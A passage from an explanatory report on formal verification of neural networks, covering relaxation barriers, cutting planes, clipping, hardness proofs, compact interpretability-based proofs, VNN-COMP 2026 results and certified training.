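Solving the relaxation perfectly improved the guarantee by about ten percentage points but still left it at least 27 points above the true value. A second experiment compared the largest provable radius for an image with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. For digit networks with ordinary training or training against attacks, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times larger. The true radius was unknown, so weak attacks may explain part of this gap, but the exact solver's results for the first question show that the relaxation accounts for much of it.

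The loss was much smaller for networks that had undergone certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove. For one such network with the same layers, the exact answer was 14.5% and the best separate relaxation gave 17.2%. The barrier therefore limits what this kind of verifier can prove about a given network, but developers can partly avoid it by training a new network this way.

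Salman and colleagues also suggested ways past the barrier, such as combining the relaxations with branch and bound. A year later, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presented another. The triangle is the tightest relaxation that considers only the neuron's total input, but that total is a weighted sum of several numbers. The paper relaxes the sum and the ReLU together, which gives a tighter result while still handling one neuron at a time. Its fast algorithm proved more than the best method subject to the barrier could.

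Other methods relax several neurons together. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, an online guide, gives k-ReLU and PRIMA as examples and notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a group. A verifier that uses these methods therefore has to keep the groups small, and may miss connections that matter.

### Cutting planes

Cutting planes are a more selective way to account for several neurons at once. Each is an extra inequality that the real network always satisfies but that excludes some of the impossible values a relaxation allows. In the two-neuron example, a ≤ b is a cutting plane, and adding one for each copy would reduce the proof from 2ᵏ cases to one.

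For a trained network, a program has to find the useful inequalities. GCP-CROWN takes cutting planes from a commercial mixed-integer solver and uses them in linear bound propagation. BICCOS derives its cutting planes from combinations of neuron states that branch and bound has already ruled out.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compares GCP-CROWN and BICCOS with plain β-CROWN. Cutting planes helped most on oval22, a set of 30 difficult image queries, of which at most 29 were provable. β-CROWN proved 20 of them and BICCOS proved 25. The benefit was small on two sets with larger networks, where BICCOS raised the total proved from 119 to 121 out of at most 168 provable queries, and from 135 to 138 out of at most 157. The extra inequalities can also slow the search. On one small image network, GCP-CROWN raised the share of images proved from 42% to 47.5%, but it also raised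 the average time per proved image from 4 seconds to about 10.

### Updating the ranges after a split

Most verifiers compute the ranges of hidden neurons once, at the start, and reuse them for every case, because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. In a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recalculating these ranges in full could take 10 seconds per case. Zhou and colleagues developed Clip-and-Verify to update the ranges for each case, which β-CROWN usually doesn't do.

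Their own small example shows what an update can achieve. The inputs are x₁, between −1 and 2, and x₂, between −2 and 1. The two hidden neurons have inputs

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

the output is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), and the property is that this is never negative. At first, z₁ can be anywhere between −2 and 22 and z₂ between −13 and 5, so both neurons are unstable.

The case z₁ ≤ 0 requires 7x₂ ≥ x₁ + 6. Since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ must be at least 5/7, and since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ can be at most 1. Within this smaller box, z₂ is at most 5 − 5/7 − 7, or about −2.7. The second neuron therefore always outputs zero, the property holds, and the verifier doesn't need to split again. With the old range for z₂, it would have had to split the second neuron as well.

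Shrinking the box this way is called relaxed clipping. The verifier does it once per case, and every neuron benefits because the verifier can reuse its existing linear expressions and just find their minimum and maximum over the smaller box. This takes 0.3 seconds in the network that needed 10 seconds for a full recalculation. Complete clipping calculates a chosen neuron's range over exactly the inputs that satisfy the condition. In the example, it shows that z₂ is at most −3. With a single condition, the only unknown is a multiplier like the β above, and the verifier can find its best value by sorting a list of candidates. A leading commercial solver for linear programs, stopped after ten steps, took more than 880 times as long and was about as accurate.

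When the verifier splits the input region into boxes, it can also use clipping to shrink them. A linear bound may be positive on part of a box and negative on the rest. The property is proved where the bound is positive, so the verifier can cut off most of that part and continue with the remainder.

### Fewer cases, but slower ones

Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on three competition benchmarks in which the verifier splits the input region. The lsnc benchmark concerns controller stability, acasxu concerns aircraft collision avoidance, and nn4sys covers networks that replace parts of computer systems. Each entry gives the number of cases and the total time for the queries that the verifier proved.

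| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases for lsnc, the largest reduction in the paper, but the time fell by only about 27% because each remaining case took much longer. On nn4sys, complete clipping removed about half the cases but took 80% longer than running without clipping. Relaxed clipping removed fewer cases but was the faster of the two on acasxu and nn4sys. The number of proved queries rose from 138 to 139 on acasxu and stayed the same on the other two.

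The times without clipping may also be too high. They carry a mark that elsewhere in the paper means the figures come from the 2024 competition report, and the paper's more detailed results for acasxu suggest a total of about 160 seconds, not 281. If the lower total is right, clipping saved very little time on acasxu overall. In the same detailed results, a single query accounted for about 5.5 million of the 7.2 million cases, and relaxed clipping cut its time from 19 seconds to under 3.

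Clipping makes a clearer difference on the hardest problems. The researchers also tried to prove that controllers for a pole balanced on a cart and for a simplified drone are stable over large ranges of positions and speeds. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN proved none of these properties within three days. With complete clipping, it proved the drone controller stable in about 22 hours, after 1.1 billion cases, far more than a person could read or write. A version with a larger region took 29 hours and nearly 1.5 billion cases. Relaxed clipping by itself ran out of time on that version.

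For image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, the improvements let it settle more queries within the time limit. Across four competition benchmarks, β-CROWN proved 334 properties, BICCOS 347, and BICCOS with clipping 366, out of at most 426. Cutting planes and clipping together closed about a third of the gap between β-CROWN's total and that upper bound.

Other recent work changes the order of the search and leaves the bounds as they are. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) improves the choice of the next neuron to split. On proofs that needed branch and bound, it made α,β-CROWN 15% to 24% faster on average, depending on the network, and completed 413 proofs instead of 411. (Researchers have also trained models to make this choice.)

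BMiner, the method from *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, skips some of the intermediate cases. Bounds nearly always improve as the verifier goes deeper into the tree, so BMiner uses the rate of improvement to estimate how many splits a branch will need, then makes them all at once. If the estimate is too high, it goes back and looks for the first case it could have settled. On 500 queries, its better version reduced the average time by 17% to 29% and proved 373 properties, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN. In the worst case, it took 16.7% longer.

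Over a longer period, the gains have been much larger. Salman and colleagues mention that Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with 300 neurons. The acasxu networks are the same size, and α,β-CROWN with relaxed clipping proved 139 properties of them in a total of 150 seconds. The tasks differ, since finding the smallest change means answering a series of queries, but people still achieved a very large speed-up by inventing better algorithms.

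When the number of cases grows exponentially, even a large reduction lets a verifier handle only a slightly larger problem. Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases for lsnc, leaving about one in 27. In the two-neuron example, a reduction of that size would allow only four more copies for the same number of cases. The single inequality a ≤ b, however, makes the splits unnecessary for any number of copies.

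## Could a better prover find shorter proofs?

In the duplicated-neuron example, the inequality a ≤ b replaced 2ᵏ cases with one. If an AI prover could find inequalities like this in real networks, it would save far more time than a faster solver, and this report's main claim would be wrong. Complexity theory almost certainly implies that some networks have true properties with no short proof, but it leaves open whether trained networks are like that. The main evidence on trained networks comes from an experiment in which people worked out how very small models do their task and used the explanation to shorten proofs.

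### Evidence that a property is false

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. This puts the search for counterexamples in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length of the evidence and the time to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the query.

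In 2017, Katz and colleagues, the developers of Reluplex, argued that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired them, confirming the result. One mistake was in using a counterexample as the evidence that the problem is in NP. A counterexample consists of real numbers, and the 2017 proof did not rule out networks whose only counterexamples have an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given this list, every output is a linear expression in the inputs, so a linear program can quickly find a matching counterexample if there is one. A standard result about linear programs then guarantees one with a manageable number of digits.

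### A logic puzzle written as a network

To show that a problem is as hard as everything else in NP, it is enough to translate one NP-complete problem into it. The usual choice is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

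(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

VNN-COMP has a benchmark, SAT ReLU, made of such formulas. Ladner and colleagues describe its networks as having one hidden layer and two outputs. A network of this form for the example has inputs a, b, c and d between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It has one ReLU for each clause:

- ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
- ReLU(a + c − b − 1)
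- ReLU(b − c − d)

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, each ReLU outputs 1 when its clause is false and 0 when it is true. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the three ReLU outputs, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true.

The network also accepts fractions, however, and setting every input to 0.5 makes all three ReLUs zero. This would work for any formula, including one with no solution. The second output, y₂, closes the loophole. For each input t, it adds

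0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − t) − ReLU(t − 0.5),

which is zero if t is 0 or 1 and positive in between. So y₂ ≤ 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. (The 2017 proof used a different formula for this purpose, which let fractions through. That was its other mistake.)

The verification query is whether any input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The input a = 1, b = c = d = 0 does. It is a solution of the formula and a counterexample to the property that no such input exists. The network has 4 inputs and 11 ReLUs. The benchmark contains 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of them have solutions. Its creator knows every correct answer in advance, so the organisers can use the benchmark to catch bugs in verifiers.

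A verifier that settled every query quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do this.

### Evidence that a property is true

Some formulas have no solution. With three variables, for example, there are eight ways to place the negations in a clause. If a formula contains all eight clauses, every choice of true and false makes exactly one of them false. No input to the corresponding network gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so the property holds, and proving it means proving that the formula has no solution. Listing eight cases is enough for three variables, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ cases, and nobody knows a kind of short evidence that works for every formula without a solution.

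The class coNP consists of problems where every "no" answer has short evidence. Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so proving that none exists is coNP-complete, meaning it is in coNP and at least as hard as every other problem in that class.

Suppose some proof system had a short proof for every true property of every network, and a fast checker that accepted only correct proofs. Then deciding whether a property holds would be in NP, because the proof would serve as short evidence. Since this problem is coNP-complete, everything else in coNP would be in NP too, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists think they are different, although nobody has proved it. If they are different, every such proof system leaves some true properties of networks without short proofs.

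The argument covers Lean proofs as well as trees of cases. A short Lean proof can set off a very long calculation when it is checked, so the proof's length has to include checking time. No prover can get around the limit once checking time is included, though a better prover is more likely to find short proofs where they exist.

### What the worst case leaves open

The limit concerns how proof length grows over all possible networks. A particular trained network could still have a short proof, and even the hardest proofs might grow more slowly than exponentially.

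The theory is more discouraging for ordinary programs. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, and in every sound proof system, some true statements about programs have no proof of any length. People still verified seL4, because its developers had written code that works for reasons they could state. Worst-case hardness therefore can't explain by itself why AI provers should do worse on networks than on software. It matters much more whether trained networks also work for reasons that someone could find and state.

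Simplifying the network does not remove the hardness. Sälzer and Lange proved that finding counterexamples is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even with one hidden layer and one output. In deeper networks, it stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) also proves hardness for one hidden layer and one output, for a very wide range of input regions.

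Limiting the number of inputs helps more. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) studies networks with one hidden layer and a second special design. With everything else fixed, including the number of inputs, the running time of its algorithms grows only as a power of the number of neurons. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. A thousand lines divide the plane into at most 500,501 regions, so most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of on and off cannot occur. With the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image, all of them can occur.

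Training produces messier weights than the exact ones in the 3-SAT networks, but that exactness doesn't seem to be what makes these networks hard to verify. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight and bias. His proof uses formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. For 600 clauses, the network's highest output is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second, and the query is whether the output ever exceeds 190. The effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses, but so does the gap between the two cases' highest outputs, and the noise almost never changes the answer.

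So no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP. This result concerns running time rather than proof length. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. His starting networks still encode logic puzzles, and there is no reason to expect training on images to produce such networks.

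Some evidence suggests that the way a network is written can make it harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network by making stable neurons unstable. The rewritten network computes exactly the same outputs but is harder to verify. A prover that recognised the rewriting could undo it and use the shorter proof for the original network. However, people introduced this structure on purpose, so the example doesn't show that training leaves similar shortcuts behind.

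### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in trained networks. They investigated whether proofs could be shortened using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that a person can understand.

They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, each from a different random starting point. Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Each has a single attention head, which computes a weighted average of information from the four positions, and no ReLU layers. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

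The researchers examined the weights and found a simple method. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, whatever the last number in the input is. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4 on average. For the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 therefore gets just over half of the total weight, and for inputs with a clear maximum it gets nearly all of it. The head then copies the number that received the most weight. (Copying is less reliable for the smallest numbers, but this matters only when all four are small.)

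The property is a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million), not local robustness. Each proof consists of a program that computes the bound from the weights and a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any model with this architecture. Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the amount of arithmetic the program performs, because the argument is tiny by comparison.

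They devised 102 versions of such a proof. The table shows some of them, with each one's average bound across the 151 models and the amount of arithmetic it takes, rounded to a power of two.

| What the proof does | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
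| Also uses the preference for larger numbers | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick described below | 2.1 million | 34.9% |
| With the trick and simplified attention scores | 4.2 million | 67.5% |

The second proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. Consider the input 50, 12, 30, 7. If the model answers 50 for every simpler input with the same maximum and last number, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7, it also answers 50 for this one. The program therefore needs to check only combinations of a maximum, a last number and one other number. It also assumes the worst order of the numbers, which loses some accuracy but saves more work.

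This proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than running the model on every input, and the advantage grows with the length of the input. By the paper's formulas, going from four numbers to ten would multiply the arithmetic needed to run every input by about 170 billion, and the arithmetic needed for this proof by about six. This is the same kind of improvement as replacing 2ᵏ cases with one inequality, but here nobody designed the network by hand.

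However, most of that improvement comes from how attention heads are built, and needs little knowledge of what a particular model has learned. Developers could build facts about that design into a solver once and use them for every model that shares it. Using the learned preference for larger numbers reduced the arithmetic by only another factor of 16 and lowered the guarantee by 25 percentage points. Simplifying the attention scores as well did not reduce the arithmetic in these models and lowered the guarantee slightly further.

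The averaging trick is better evidence for the value of a clever proof. Suppose we want the minimum of f + g, where f = y and g = −y + z, with y between 0 and 1 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. Minimising f and g separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1.1 = −1.1, which is too low because it uses y = 0 for f and y = 1 for g. The trick moves the average of g over z, which is −y, into the first term. The two terms become y − y = 0 and z, so the bound is −0.1, which is the true minimum. In the proofs for the trained models, this change raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of arithmetic. An AI prover might well find similar improvements.

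### Small errors that add up

The strongest simple pattern in the models' attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one. A proof could keep only this pattern and set a small limit on everything else, but the scores are a product of several matrices, and computing it takes a lot of the arithmetic that a short proof is supposed to avoid. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately instead, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

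A variation on the duplicated neurons shows how this happens. Suppose 100 copies share one input x between 0 and 1, and training has made them slightly different, so that each outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(wx). In 52 copies w is 0.98, and in the other 48 it is 1.02. Most of the differences cancel, so the sum is at most 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. A proof that uses only the fact that every w is within 0.02 of 1 can't give a bound below 100 × 0.02 = 2, which is 25 times too large.

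Here, it is easy to find the cancellation by adding up the 100 weights. In a deep network, finding it may take a lot of computation, because how errors combine depends on which ReLUs are on. The fast verifiers lose accuracy for a similar reason when they relax each neuron separately. An explanation of the network's main method does not help, because it leaves out these errors.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors fail to build up. If they are right, some true properties of ordinary trained networks may have no short proof, even though the networks have nothing to do with 3-SAT. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of how errors typically combine, but the result would no longer be a proof about every input.

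The guarantee also depends on how accurate the explanation is. Proofs of the same length generally gave better guarantees for models that followed the simple pattern more closely. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to the pattern accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

### From toy models to larger ones

Researchers have since applied compact proofs to models that learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) and more general mathematical operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes this work and identifies the main bottleneck for larger models as writing the proofs, which people had done by hand. If that is correct, AI provers could help a great deal, because they have reduced the work of writing proofs.

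The paper proposes to avoid writing a new proof for each model by using a crosscoder, a second model trained to describe the first one's internal activity in terms of simpler features. A general procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model that has a crosscoder. The early results are encouraging but informal. With crosscoders trained to make this easier, models kept a significant share of their performance when only the strongest feature counted for each neuron and input. Building a formal proof from this kind of understanding remains to be done. Faster proof writing could also move the bottleneck elsewhere, because the proof would still have to deal with errors that add up.

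Other researchers are automating the search for explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method, with provable guarantees, for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour. An AI prover could start from these circuits, but it would still need to bound what the parts do together.

### What an AI prover would have to discover

To shorten a solver's proof, an AI prover has to find a fact that makes most of the tree of cases unnecessary. Translating the finished tree into Lean would not make it shorter.

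A better prover following the approach of Gross and colleagues would look for a regularity in the weights, write a program that uses the regularity to compute a bound, and prove that the bound is valid for any weights. The last step is ordinary proof engineering for a short program, which suits current AI provers well, but finding the regularity is closer to scientific research.

The prover could, however, make many guesses safely. If it has proved the program valid for all weights, a wrong explanation can weaken the bound but cannot make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations by whether they give a tight bound with little computation. An AI system could therefore propose explanations, run the programs and keep the best explanations, much as an AI prover revises a proof after an error from Lean. A weak bound would be less informative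 than a Lean error, since it can mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that the leftover errors are too large.

Retraining may be less of a problem than it seemed for lemmas about individual neurons. The same 102 proof strategies worked on all 151 models, which had different weights, and the researchers checked the approach on another 604 models with inputs of various lengths. When training repeatedly produces the same method, one discovery can be used for many networks. After retraining, someone can rerun the program without proving anything new, although the new bound may be weaker.

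Short proofs are most likely for networks that learn a simple rule, repeat the same structure many times or have only a few inputs, provided the property leaves enough room for the leftover errors. A controller that must keep a car within wide limits might qualify. An image classifier is much harder, because its margin may depend on thousands of small contributions, and a short proof would need a reason why they never add up against the correct class. Gross and colleagues had no such reason for the errors even in a model that picks the largest of four numbers.

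## How large a network can be verified today?

Researchers have written compact proofs only for very small models so far, so verifying larger networks still depends on general solvers. VNN-COMP 2026 is the broadest test of these solvers. The winning tool proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and biases learned in training), but it failed on more than a third of the queries about networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a solver will succeed. The number of inputs that may change, the size of those changes, the operations the network performs, and the training method often matter more.

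### What the competition total means

Each team could choose one of three rented Amazon servers of equal cost. Most, including the winner, chose one with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a graphics processor with another 24 GB. The regular track consisted of 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for, with 3,373 queries about 467 networks. The time limits add up to 132 hours, an average of about 2 minutes 20 seconds per query.

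α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the queries, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, a tool written largely by an AI system, came second with 3,108.

The total depends heavily on which queries are in the track. Almost a third of them come from the safeNLP benchmark, whose two networks have about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these queries. Unlike the 94% figure, the official scores avoid this problem by giving every benchmark equal weight.

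The total also mixes proofs with counterexamples. A tool can search for counterexamples by running the network, which is feasible for much larger networks than proving a property is. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled 36 of 45 queries, all with counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. In the smaller extended track, α,β-CROWN settled all 245 queries but proved 91 properties. On three of that track's six benchmarks, no tool proved anything. One of the three, from Collins Aerospace, has networks with 1.2 million inputs, more than any other benchmark in the competition.

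The people who propose benchmarks usually know the tools well, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. Proposers choose the time limits and often adapt the networks to what verifiers can handle. For an object-detection benchmark, the team replaced the main part of a well-known network, YOLOv2, with a much smaller one. Another benchmark is based on database software that uses a tree of small networks, where the first network's output determines which one runs next. Verifiers have trouble with this selection step, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree.

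However, some filtering makes the queries harder. For three of its image benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed the queries that a basic version of CROWN could already prove. For one of the three, it also removed nearly all the images for which an attack had found a counterexample. The success rate on the remaining queries may be lower than it would be for randomly chosen images. The 94% therefore measures how well the tool does on problems that the field considers interesting and roughly within reach, not on networks in general.

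Many of the queries are easy enough for a deliberately simple entrant, SuperSimple, to settle. It tries an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if these fail, without ever splitting a problem into cases. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 1,551 queries, including 149 of 150 on a malware benchmark. But it proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, so most of the winner's proofs probably needed more advanced methods.

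α,β-CROWN left 209 queries in the regular track unsettled, and 190 of them came from five image classification benchmarks.

The competition is also a poor record of progress because its benchmarks change. The 2025 edition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), while the 2026 edition had 24 and 6. A rising or falling total could reflect only a different mix of queries. The organisers are considering a fixed set of benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

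### Parameters, inputs and the size of the change

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks from the regular track. Each pixel of a colour image counts as three inputs.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| TLLVerifyBench (specially structured networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
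| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (slightly larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks tell an aircraft which way to turn, based on five numbers about its situation. When researchers first tried to verify them, a query took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. Splitting the input region works well because the networks have only five inputs, so verifiers can prove properties that cover wide ranges of situations.

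TLLVerifyBench shows how much having few inputs helps verification. Its largest networks have 67 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but only two inputs. Many of their weights are zero because the networks are a special branching design rewritten as an ordinary network. Five tools settled all 32 queries.

VGG-16, a 2014 classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, has many parameters and many inputs. The benchmark has 18 queries, with an average time limit of 20 minutes, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them. However, the queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, so each early neuron depends on only a small patch of the image. If one pixel changes, most early neurons keep the same value, and the verifier has far less uncertainty to account for. A proof about one pixel also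 protects against very little, since an attacker could change any of the others.

Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when a robot's camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 queries on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera would normally move much further than that between two frames.

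The vision transformers are small but much harder to verify. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention heads to combine information from them. The α,β-CROWN team greatly simplified these networks, which have two or three layers with three attention heads each and classify only about 60% of the original images correctly. Each query allows every colour value to change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200.

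Attention is hard to verify because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose both factors equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. The product x² is never negative, but a verifier that keeps a separate range for each factor has to allow for products as low as −1. Splitting the range of x helps less than it does for a ReLU, because x² is still curved on every piece, so straight-line bounds only get gradually closer. The softmax function then turns the products into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, which adds more curves.

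One entrant, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties, but there are good reasons to doubt this. The next-best tool proved 123, and on CIFAR-100 ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. On the transformer benchmark, they had almost no way to catch a wrong "holds" answer, because the proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples.

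Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Standard programs for linear bound propagation keep all the weights and bound coefficients on one graphics processor, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains. Its method spreads them over several processors with techniques that developers already use to train large models. This allows programs to compute bounds for larger networks, but it does not make the bounds tighter.

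### Networks trained to be easier to verify

Robustness properties of trained networks are often false, and no solver or AI prover can prove a false property. In a benchmark from the team behind the CORA verifier, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 127 of 180 queries and proved the property in only 25, even though two thirds of the networks had been trained for robustness. Developers can get more proofs by changing the network.

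Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer for each training image. Adversarial training also looks for a harmful change to each image and trains the network to resist it. This makes the network more robust, but a verifier may still be unable to prove that robustness. Certified training uses a verifier's method to compute, for each image, a guaranteed bound on how badly the network could do anywhere in the allowed region, and adjusts the weights to improve that bound. Developers usually use interval bounds because they are quick to compute. Training this way keeps the intervals narrow and makes fewer neurons unstable.

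Training a network to be easier to verify lowers its accuracy, because the network can no longer rely on useful patterns in the image that a small change could disrupt. Training on a strict interval bound lowers accuracy the most, so a recent method called MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the loss under attack and the loss computed from the interval bound.

Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results. In the table, "accuracy" is the share of unchanged images classified correctly, and "proved" is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved that no allowed change alters the answer. The last column adds the timeouts to the proved share, to show what it would be if every unsettled property were true.

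| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out | Proved, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
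| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, and good networks with ordinary training classify more than 95% of them correctly. Networks that have to resist changes of 2/255 reach about 84%, and those that have to resist changes of 8/255 reach only 57%. Most people would barely notice either change. Few developers would accept this loss of accuracy unless they badly needed the guarantee.

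Even with training designed to help the verifier, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5%) timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, they used about 832 hours of computing without producing an answer. These timeouts make it impossible to tell whether the standard or the wide network is more robust in any of the three pairs. For CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, the true share of robust images lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The ranges overlap for the other two pairs as well.

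The wide network for changes of 2/255 is more accurate than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN proved less about it and timed out more than twice as often. Until verifiers improve, a larger network may therefore not help developers who want both accuracy and proofs.

For VNN-COMP, Kaulen selected ten queries per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The tools had an average of six minutes per query. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 queries, and Vibecheck was next with 33. Kaulen concludes that verification time is becoming a major bottleneck for this kind of training, because a more robust network is of limited use if nobody can verify its robustness.

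### Language models

In the safeNLP text benchmark, the tools verify only a small classifier that takes 30 numbers as input and has one hidden layer. They do not verify Sentence-BERT, the separate model that first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. To verify a language model itself, a tool has to follow a set of possible inputs through every attention head and every layer.

The largest attempt to do so is on GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether attention heads keep behaving the same way when the input changes slightly. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The input region contains every embedding whose numbers each differ from the original's by at most ε. One property the paper studies is whether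 a head gives the most weight to the same token throughout this region.

Zhang and colleagues describe the possible values inside the model with a version of a zonotope. An ordinary zonotope is a central point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. If two quantities share an unknown, the zonotope captures how they vary together. Their version also allows products of unknowns. This keeps the x² example exact, because the verifier treats both factors as the same x rather than as two independent numbers.

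They also use the fact that a head's attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose the weights of three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. A verifier that looks at each range separately can't prove that the first token always gets the most weight, because the first two could both have a weight of 0.5. But the three lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which proves that the first token always gets the most.

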